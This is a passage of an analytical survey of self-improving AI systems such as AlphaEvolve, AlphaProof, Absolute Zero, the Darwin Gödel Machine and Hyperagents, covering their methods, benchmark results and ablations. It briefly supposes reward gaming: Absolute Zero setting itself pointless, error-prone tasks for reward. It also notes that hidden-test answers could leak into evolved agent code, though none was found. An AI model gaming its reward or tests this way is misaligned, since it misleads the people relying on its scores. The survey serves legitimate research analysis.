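Here $c$ and $m$ are the shares of a machine's free processing capacity and free memory that the job would use. A machine scores −3 if the job would use half of each, and −5.25 if it would use 80% of the free processing capacity and 20% of the free memory. The scheduler gives priority to machines with higher scores, so it avoids using up one resource while the other sits idle.

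AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads, and the researchers then tested it on workloads that hadn't been used to develop it. After Google adopted the rule, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources compared with the previous rule. Google chose it over a neural network trained for the same job because it performed better and engineers could read, debug and deploy it more easily, which is a practical argument for having a neural system write symbolic code.

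### How much AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve also improved some of the code that trains Gemini, the family of models that writes its proposals. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, which the hardware splits into tiles. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing tile sizes and timed each candidate on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The operation ran 23% faster on average with the rule it found than with the one experts had designed, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

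This is feedback from a system to the model inside it, but the effect is small, since a 100-day training run would finish one day sooner. If a 23% speedup saves only 1%, the operation must account for about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. Further gains would have to come from other parts of the training code. If each round of improvement saved another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, and Novikov and colleagues say that each round takes months.

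Faster training alone doesn't make Gemini better, either. Google could use the saved time to train a stronger model, which should make better proposals. Novikov and colleagues also suggest training future models on AlphaEvolve's discoveries. They show that AlphaEvolve slightly sped up Gemini's training, but they don't measure whether either approach leads to a better AlphaEvolve.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from a year later, reports that the company now regularly uses the system to help design its next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training, so we can't tell from it whether the 1% has grown.

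Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites EvoX, a new system for "meta-evolution". Researchers have also adapted AlphaEvolve to new kinds of code, such as code for computing on encrypted data in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). This work makes the method cheaper and more widely useful, but the method still needs a scoring function, which the user typically supplies, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

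### AlphaProof learns from a proof checker

AlphaEvolve stores its discoveries as programs and does not change its language models. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, writes proofs in Lean and uses verified results to update a network's weights (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

A neural network with three billion parameters reads the current state of a proof, suggests possible next steps, and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, which rejects invalid steps and reports what is left to prove. When the search completes a proof, the network trains on the steps that worked, but not on failed attempts, and becomes more likely to suggest steps similar to those that worked.

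Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch because a proof is either complete or not. Without partial credit, FunSearch cannot identify and build on the failed attempts that came closest. AlphaProof avoids this difficulty by training on a huge range of problems, so it can solve easier ones before attempting harder ones.

A language model supplied these problems by translating about one million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, often producing several versions of each. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, it got 60% of the translations right. Mistranslated problems were still useful, because they were mathematical statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof also helped improve the translator by checking whether new translations were equivalent to ones written by experts. The translator then trained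 on the new translations that passed.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The table shows how many it solved with different amounts of computing per problem.

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
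| 12 hours on one TPU | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

In the extra training, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of a hard problem, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof trains on these while it keeps trying the original. On the Olympiad problems, this training added 10.5 points with 360 times as much computing, and 10.2 more with another hundredfold increase.

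The best evidence for the training loop in Hubert and colleagues' paper is a comparison between earlier and later versions of the network, because they don't test the system with its main components removed one at a time. The final version solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps, a level earlier versions couldn't reach even with vastly more search. Training produced lasting improvement at a task, but it took about 80,000 TPU-days, plus another 100,000 to translate the problems.

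At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, which brought the total to 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. People translated the problems into Lean, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days. Neither system solved either of the combinatorics problems.

### Absolute Zero sets its own tasks

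Most of AlphaProof's training problems began as problems that people wrote. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write its own problems. The model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The same model then has to predict the output, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Python checks the answer.

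The model also earns a reward for proposing useful tasks. If it solves a task in a fraction $\bar r$ of its attempts, the reward for having proposed that task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model attempts each task eight times. A task it always or never solves gets a reward of 0, one it solves four times gets 0.5, and one it solves once gets 0.875. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to tasks the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty.

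Training raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on tests of code and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size, trained by a similar method on problems that people had selected, scored 48.6. The new model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all the training tasks involved code. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with three billion parameters to 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

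"Zero" refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code, so some of the gain may come from bringing out existing abilities. Results also depended on the starting model. Llama 3.1, from a different model family, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human problems.

Zhao and colleagues tested the components on a general-purpose model, whose score rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method. The score reached 43.3 when the model trained only on output-prediction tasks, 43.8 when it was no longer shown its earlier tasks as examples, and 45.4 when it was trained to solve tasks but not to propose them. Learning to propose better tasks, the part of this system that comes closest to getting better at self-improvement, therefore contributed only 1.4 of the 7 points.

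Still, Absolute Zero uses Python to check which answers are right, which gives it an important advantage over closed loops in which a model trains on its own judgments of its answers.

### Does mathematics need an explicit checker?

In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean, and finished within the contestants' time limits. These results weakened the view, suggested by AlphaProof's silver medal the year before, that AI would need a proof checker to do difficult mathematics reliably.

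A model can therefore find and write correct proofs at this level without consulting a checker, though it may have needed one during training. Zhao and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in AI reasoning to training that rewards answers a program can verify. People also had to grade the Olympiad proofs, which was practical because the proofs were few and fairly short.

Human grading would have been impractical for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude and released it in November 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified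 it the next day, as they explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports successful checks of a later 76,000-line version.

Much of the new AI mathematics still comes without a formal proof. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45% included code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Lean is very good at catching such errors.

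AI systems can find proofs without an explicit checker, but people need one to rely on proofs that are too long or too numerous to read. They would also need one to rely on a system that improves itself for hundreds of rounds, because it would have to build on thousands of its own results that nobody had read, and one undetected error could affect everything that came after it.

The Riemann proof is strong evidence of what AI can do, but not of self-improvement. Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Finding a proof also doesn't change the system that found it. To test for self-improvement, researchers would have to feed the system's results back into it, as training data or as a library of theorems, and then run the usual matched comparison.

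### Where a fixed score stops helping

A fixed score can guide improvement only in what it measures. Google's scheduling rule became better at using spare capacity under workloads like those in the simulator, but that process would not have made AlphaEvolve better at designing an experiment or judging an argument. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's main limitation is its need for an automatic evaluator, which rules out many problems in the natural sciences, where only some experiments can be simulated or automated.

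Improvement also stops when a system reaches the best possible score. Novikov and colleagues think many of the mathematical solutions AlphaEvolve matched are already the best possible. If so, more computing or a better model will not raise those scores, and the system needs another problem.

Turning a new problem into a score takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The constraints and scores stayed fixed during each run, but people revised them between runs and so deserve some of the credit for the improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could modify its own problem-solving rules, also depended heavily for its success on its user, who interpreted the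 results and removed unproductive rules.

To keep improving without a fixed end point, a system would need a growing supply of problems and a reliable way to check each one. Yang and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks quickly become outdated, so evaluation has to adapt as the system improves. Absolute Zero and AlphaProof show that part of this is possible. Absolute Zero can run a program that no person has seen in Python to find its output, and AlphaProof can use Lean to check a proof of any statement that can be written in Lean.

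But neither tool measures whether a problem is worth solving. Absolute Zero could earn high rewards by setting itself long, pointless calculations in which it usually makes a mistake. Lean will accept any number of correct but trivial theorems. Hubert and colleagues note that research mathematics also requires new concepts, while AlphaProof works with a fixed library of existing ones. They regard mathematical taste as an open question.

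One partial solution is to judge new problems by whether practising on them helps with others. Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics are encouraging because they came from training on code tasks. However, the researchers could detect those gains only by using mathematics tests that the system had neither written nor trained on. An expanding system would need similar tests for each new kind of ability. The old tests would also have to stay unchanged, because a rising score on problems the system chose itself could mean that the problems were getting easier.

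## Agents that rewrite their own code

Researchers can also run a search like AlphaEvolve's on an agent's own scaffold. They score each version of the agent on a benchmark, and each version can write the next.

### Three early systems

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an improver, a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code:

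$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u,\ I_{t-1},\ L)$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds, $L$ is the frozen language model, and $\hat u$ is the average score of the solutions an improver finds on practice tasks. STOP can edit only the improver. GPT-4 rewrote it to use standard search methods, such as keeping the three best attempts so far and building on them. An improver developed on one puzzle also beat the original on five new kinds of problem. On one, a logic problem called 3-SAT, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, performance fell over the rounds, so the loop seems to need a model that already writes fairly good code.

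*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can replace any of its own code in memory while it runs, including the code that solves tasks and the routine that decides what to edit next. With GPT-3.5 answering the questions, its accuracy on a multilingual mathematics test rose from 28.0% to 64.2%. In one run on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, the agent failed six times to improve a method based on the language model, then replaced it with an ordinary search program that solved every puzzle. When the researchers lifted all restrictions, scores rose much further, mainly because the agent started calling stronger models such as GPT-4o. However, of 100 trials on the mathematics test, 14 ended with a worse agent than they started with, and 4 stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement routine.

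*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) applied the idea to realistic software work with SICA, an agent that can edit its entire Python codebase. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best version so far runs each round. One of its sub-agents studies the record of earlier versions and proposes a change, and another writes it. SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Always building on the best version has a drawback, because that version may not lead to better ones.

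### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine to avoid such dead ends. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen model and two tools. One tool runs shell commands. The other views, creates or overwrites whole files, but can't change part of a file. The system keeps every working version in an archive, and any version without a perfect score can become a parent. The chance of picking agent $i$ is proportional to

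$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, another solves 40% and has none, and the last solves 20% and has none. Their chances are 24%, 65% and 11%. The formula favours good agents that the system has not yet explored much, and it never rules out a weak one.

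Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of one failed attempt, the hidden tests and their results. It then proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request, and the parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code. Zhang and colleagues used o1 to choose the changes because it reasoned better than the other models available, but they see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent diagnose its own failures.

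Because o1 has access to the hidden tests, its suggestions could leak answers into the agent's code. The researchers inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

The new agent then goes through staged tests, which limit spending on weak agents. It first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.

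A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it performs no better than its parent. About half of the new agents in the SWE-bench run met this condition. Because the older versions remain available, a bad rewrite does little harm, even without the proof that Schmidhuber's machine requires.

The model's weights, the tests, the formula for choosing parents and the rule for admission all stay fixed. (A later system, Hyperagents, can edit more of the improvement procedure.)

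### What 80 iterations produced

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. On a subset of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, though the best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

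The discovered changes would be familiar to a software engineer. The editing tool could now show selected lines and replace specific text. The agent also began making several attempts at a task, taking earlier attempts into account, and having a model choose the best result. Some of the gain therefore comes from using more computation per task. Zhang and colleagues say that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

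Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

The best agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked, but did worse than the leading closed-source systems. On Polyglot, it did much better than Aider, a coding agent whose human developers had been testing it on that benchmark.

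### Which parts mattered

Zhang and colleagues tested versions that each lacked one part of the design to see which parts were responsible. The Polyglot scores in this table are for the 50-task subset.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
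| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, the system made almost no progress, because one bad change left a worse agent to write the next change. Keeping weaker agents as possible parents raised scores by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, compared with always choosing the best agent.

The version in which the starting agent writes every change is the most relevant to self-improvement. Its agents get better at solving tasks, but the agent that modifies them does not. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system, so about three-fifths of the improvement didn't require the system to get better at improving itself. The remaining 11 and 10 points are evidence that better coding agents also write better changes to their own code. A larger share of new agents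 could still edit code in the full system (51.3%, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote every change), which supports the same conclusion.

However, the full system cost about $22,000 per SWE-bench run, and each of the weaker versions cost about $10,000. Some of this difference comes from the full system's success, because the staged tests spend more on promising agents. Zhang and colleagues also report that gains tapered off quickly when the starting agent wrote every change, so a larger budget may not have helped that version much. Still, they matched the number of iterations, not the amount spent. They repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeats of the weaker versions.

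A cleaner test would have the first and last agents improve the same code, in a matched comparison like the one on MetaRSI-v1. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) gives STOP as another example of a matched comparison, because Zelikman and colleagues measured each round's improver on the same tasks and initial solutions.

### Do the changes help other models?

If the system had only learned the quirks of one model or benchmark, its changes should fail on others. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from each run and replaced its language model without evolving the agent further.

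| Benchmark | Model solving the tasks | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, as in the run | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The changes clearly transferred on SWE-bench, where the gain was larger with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model the system had used while evolving. They hardly transferred on Polyglot, where the gains were 1.3 and 1.2 points. Gains that small are weak evidence of generality, although Zhang and colleagues cite both sets of results as support for it. A more natural reading is that the Polyglot run mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't.

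Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. SWE-bench tasks often require edits to several files, while Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one, so the harder benchmark may have produced more useful tools. In a separate run, an agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

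### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA both use an agent's own score to decide which agents to build on. To test whether that score predicts how well the agent's descendants will do, Wang and colleagues compared every parent's score with the best score among its descendants after each run finished. The correlations (0 means no prediction and 1 means perfect prediction) ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 across the two systems and two benchmarks.

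Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores whole families. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants, and the system estimates an agent's promise as the share of tests its clade has passed:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. As an example, suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent has attempted 20 tests.

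| Agent | Own tests passed | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 6 | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| B | 8 | 11 | 14 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

Agent A codes better than agent B, but both of A's children are worse than A, while both of B's children are better than B. If the Darwin Gödel Machine had to choose between them, it would pick A 65% of the time. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. For each clade, meaning an agent and its descendants, it draws a plausible success rate at random, using a wider range for clades it has tested less, and picks the clade with the highest draw. It doesn't always pick the clade with the highest estimate, because one with few results may be better than its estimate.

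Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true value of this measure could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, and that finding proofs uses no resources. The real system can only estimate the measure from a limited number of tests.

The estimate correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The researchers left out each agent's own results and the branch with its best descendant, so that the score being predicted was not used to predict itself. These correlations weight agents with more test results more heavily. With equal weights, the SWE-bench correlation drops to 0.51, not far above the 0.44 and 0.41 for agents' own scores, while the Polyglot correlation rises to 0.87. The comparison is also imperfect because each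 method produced its own family tree.

Agent B's family might do well because B is good at modifying code, or because its children inherited a sound design that is easy to build on. Either is a good reason to choose B as a parent, but only the first means B is skilled at self-improvement.

Wang and colleagues compared all three systems using the same starting agent and up to 800 test attempts. With GPT-5 mini solving the tasks, the starting agent solved 40.0% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, SICA's best agent 50.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 56.7%. The last two differ by only two tasks. SICA also ran into repeated errors after 360 attempts. On Polyglot, SICA's best agent scored 25.4%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 27.1% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 30.5%.

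The time savings were larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. The clade measure doesn't explain all of the time saved, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time, can stop testing a weak one early, and keeps every processor busy by creating and testing agents in parallel.

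In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the system raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of the non-overlapping tasks tested from another version of the benchmark, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent.

### Writing tools during the task

All these systems spend days or weeks searching for an agent and then use it unchanged. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) skips that search. Its agent starts each task with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model only shell commands. The instructions allow the model to write its own tools, and after every step it receives a reminder to consider whether a new one would help.

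Many of the tools are ordinary editors and search programs, but others suit only one problem. In one task involving library catalogues, the agent had to work with records in a specialised format, some of them in binary files, so it wrote a program that printed them in readable form. Nobody would have included that tool in a general coding agent, and the agent could not have known it needed one until it had looked at the problem.

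The table gives scores on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

Having the agent write tools added 3 to 5 points at little extra cost, but it can lower scores with a weak model. On a 50-task sample, GPT-5 nano's score fell from 44% to 14% because the model failed to identify what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

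With GPT-5 mini, Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0% of a set of 60 tasks, compared with 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent. The two systems started from different scaffolds, so this result doesn't show that writing tools during a task works better than a long search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's starting agent solved only 40% of those tasks, while Live-SWE-agent's starting agent, mini-SWE-agent, solves about 60% of the full benchmark with the same model without writing any tools.

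Live-SWE-agent also discards its tools when the task ends, so it starts the next task from the same 100 lines of code. By the definitions used for the other systems, it adapts to each problem but doesn't improve over time. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later tasks, which would make it more like the other systems.

### Better use of a fixed model

The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench score rose by 30 points without any change to the model's weights. The model could already solve many of these problems, but the starting scaffold limited its performance. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0%, slightly worse than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. Xia and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 46% of a 50-task sample in mini-SWE-agent, which has even fewer tools than the starting agent. The samples differ, so the comparison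 is rough, but it suggests that most of the 40-point gain came from removing a handicap that a simple, sensible scaffold doesn't have. The evolved agent still seems to be about 13 points better than that scaffold.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's longer run allows a closer comparison with mini-SWE-agent, since both scores cover the full 500-task benchmark and use GPT-5 mini. After 8,000 test attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent solved 61.4% of the tasks. Mini-SWE-agent solved 59.8%, or eight fewer tasks.

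Gains have also tended to be smaller when the starting agent was stronger. In the results that *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) collects, SICA gained 36 points from a start of 17% and the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 from 20%. HarnessFix, which repairs scaffolds using records of their failures, gained 12 from 45.3%, and Live-SWE-agent gained 4.8 from 70.6%. Stronger agents have fewer failures left to fix, but this explains only part of the difference, because Live-SWE-agent also eliminated a smaller share of its starting agent's failures (16%) than the Darwin Gödel Machine did (38%). These systems used different models and sets of tasks, so the pattern may not hold in general.

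Better models in simple scaffolds have since outscored the evolved agents. By November 2025, all four models in the Live-SWE-agent table scored well above 50% with the 100-line scaffold. GPT-5 mini reached 59.8% at about four cents per task, while Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply nearly six dollars per task for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those scores are a year old, and current models are much stronger. On Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% in the unmodified starting agent, more than the 30.7% that o3-mini reached after the whole evolutionary run.

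Improving the scaffold is still useful. An agent evolved around one model can improve the next model's performance, as the SWE-bench transfer results show, and the strongest models that Xia and colleagues tested still did better when they could write their own tools. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), an outside analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's published results, treats them, rightly I think, as evidence that an agent can redesign its own code and solve many more tasks, but not as proof of unbounded self-improvement. A better editing tool helps a model that knows what to change but keeps damaging the file, not one that can't work out what is wrong. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model's abilities limit their system.

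## Systems that rewrite their own improvement procedure

About two-fifths of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain seems to have come from agents getting better at changing their own code. This was possible because the benchmark and self-improvement required the same skill, coding.

Most tasks don't have this property. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of writing poetry. A version that writes better poems hasn't become better at reading error logs or editing Python, so it has no advantage over its parent when it writes the next version. The Darwin Gödel Machine also decides what to change by following fixed instructions to plan improvements to the agent's coding. People would have to rewrite those instructions to use the system for poetry.

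### The regress of supervisors

A developer could have a separate program improve the poet. Zhang and colleagues call this program the meta agent, and the poet the task agent. But if the meta agent is fixed, its design limits how the poet can change. For example, a meta agent that only rewrites prompts will never give the poet a rhyming dictionary. A third program could improve the meta agent, but the program at the top would still be fixed, however many levels the developer added.

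Hyperagents puts the task agent and the meta agent in one Python program and lets the meta agent edit all of it, including itself. The resulting meta agent, which may work differently, can then write the next version. STOP and Gödel Agent could already edit their own improvement routines. Hyperagents combines this ability with the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and also tests whether an improved procedure still works on a new kind of task.

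The starting program is deliberately simple. The task agent sends the problem to a language model once and returns the response. The meta agent has a shell, a file editor, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of iterations left. A one-sentence instruction tells it to modify any part of the code.

In the main experiments, the system can't change the language model, the task data, the scoring, the number of iterations or the rule for choosing parents. The regress remains, because the top level is still a loop that people wrote and the system can't edit. Zhang and colleagues accept that every real system has some fixed boundary, but say theirs moves it substantially outward.

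### Results on paper review and robot control

On the Polyglot coding benchmark, Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its median score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the earlier system's rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The other two tasks test the idea outside ordinary coding benchmarks. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns. The agents practised by writing reward functions for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

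Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. Each run covered both tasks and lasted 100 iterations. The table gives median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent writing every change | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
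| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Earlier hand-built reviewer, or default reward | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review greatly overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't format its answers as required, so even a correct judgement counted as wrong. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent that formatted its answers correctly and accepted every paper would score about 0.5. The improvement in judgement is therefore closer to 0.2 than to 0.7.

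The same caution applies to the other zeros. A median of 0.0 means that in at least three of the five runs, the best agent still couldn't return a usable answer. The comparison with the fixed meta agent therefore mainly shows that the evolving meta agents found and repaired this fault, while the fixed one usually didn't.

The robot results are more informative. The default reward is based on the robot's height, which teaches it to stand as tall as it can. Hyperagents almost always produced agents whose rewards made the robot jump, which requires rewarding it for crouching first. The hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine often failed to get past rewards that made the robot stand tall.

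However, Hyperagents' advantage over the hand-customized system was not statistically significant on either task. With five runs per method, an exact version of the researchers' test can find a significant difference only if all five comparisons favour the same method, so it could easily miss a real advantage. The results support the more modest conclusion that the system can produce on its own roughly what engineers would otherwise write for each new task, which would still save them a lot of work.

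### Measuring skill at improvement

A better final score doesn't show that the meta agent improved. Suppose any meta agent would raise system A's score by 0.1 and system B's by 0.8. If an early meta agent works on A and a later one works on B, the later one will look far better even though the two are equally good. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* uses a similar example to argue for "swap tests", its term for matched comparisons like the one on MetaRSI-v1. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 reported a swap test.

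Zhang and colleagues measure a meta agent's skill with improvement@k. The meta agent starts from a task agent $A$ and writes up to $k$ new versions. The researchers pick the version $A^*$ with the best score on a set of validation problems, and then compare it with $A$ on separate test problems:

$$\text{improvement@}k = S(A^*) - S(A)$$

where $S$ is the test score. The meta agent stays fixed throughout, so the result reflects the skill it had at the start.

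For example, suppose $A$ scores 0.20 on the test and the meta agent writes three new versions.

| Version | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The second version has the best validation score, so improvement@3 is 0.42 − 0.20 = 0.22. The third scores higher on the test, but choosing it for that reason would mean using the test to select the winner. The measure also counts gains of the same size equally, although going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than from 0.0 to 0.1.

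### Does the skill transfer?

If a meta agent has learned a general skill, it should be able to improve kinds of task agents it has never worked on. Zhang and colleagues tested this on grading Olympiad mathematics. The task agent reads a problem, a reference solution, marking guidelines and an attempted solution, then assigns one of four grades. Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

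The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on papers and robots, choosing the one whose descendants had improved most within a few generations. Each hyperagent's meta agent then wrote 50 new versions for the grading task. The median improvement@50 was 0.630, compared with 0.0 for both the original meta agent and agents from the hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* objected that this test transferred the task agent together with the meta agent, so either could be responsible for the gain. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* tests the two separately. In one condition, the researchers undid every change to the meta agent and kept the evolved task agent, and in another they did the reverse.

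| What they transferred | Improvement@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
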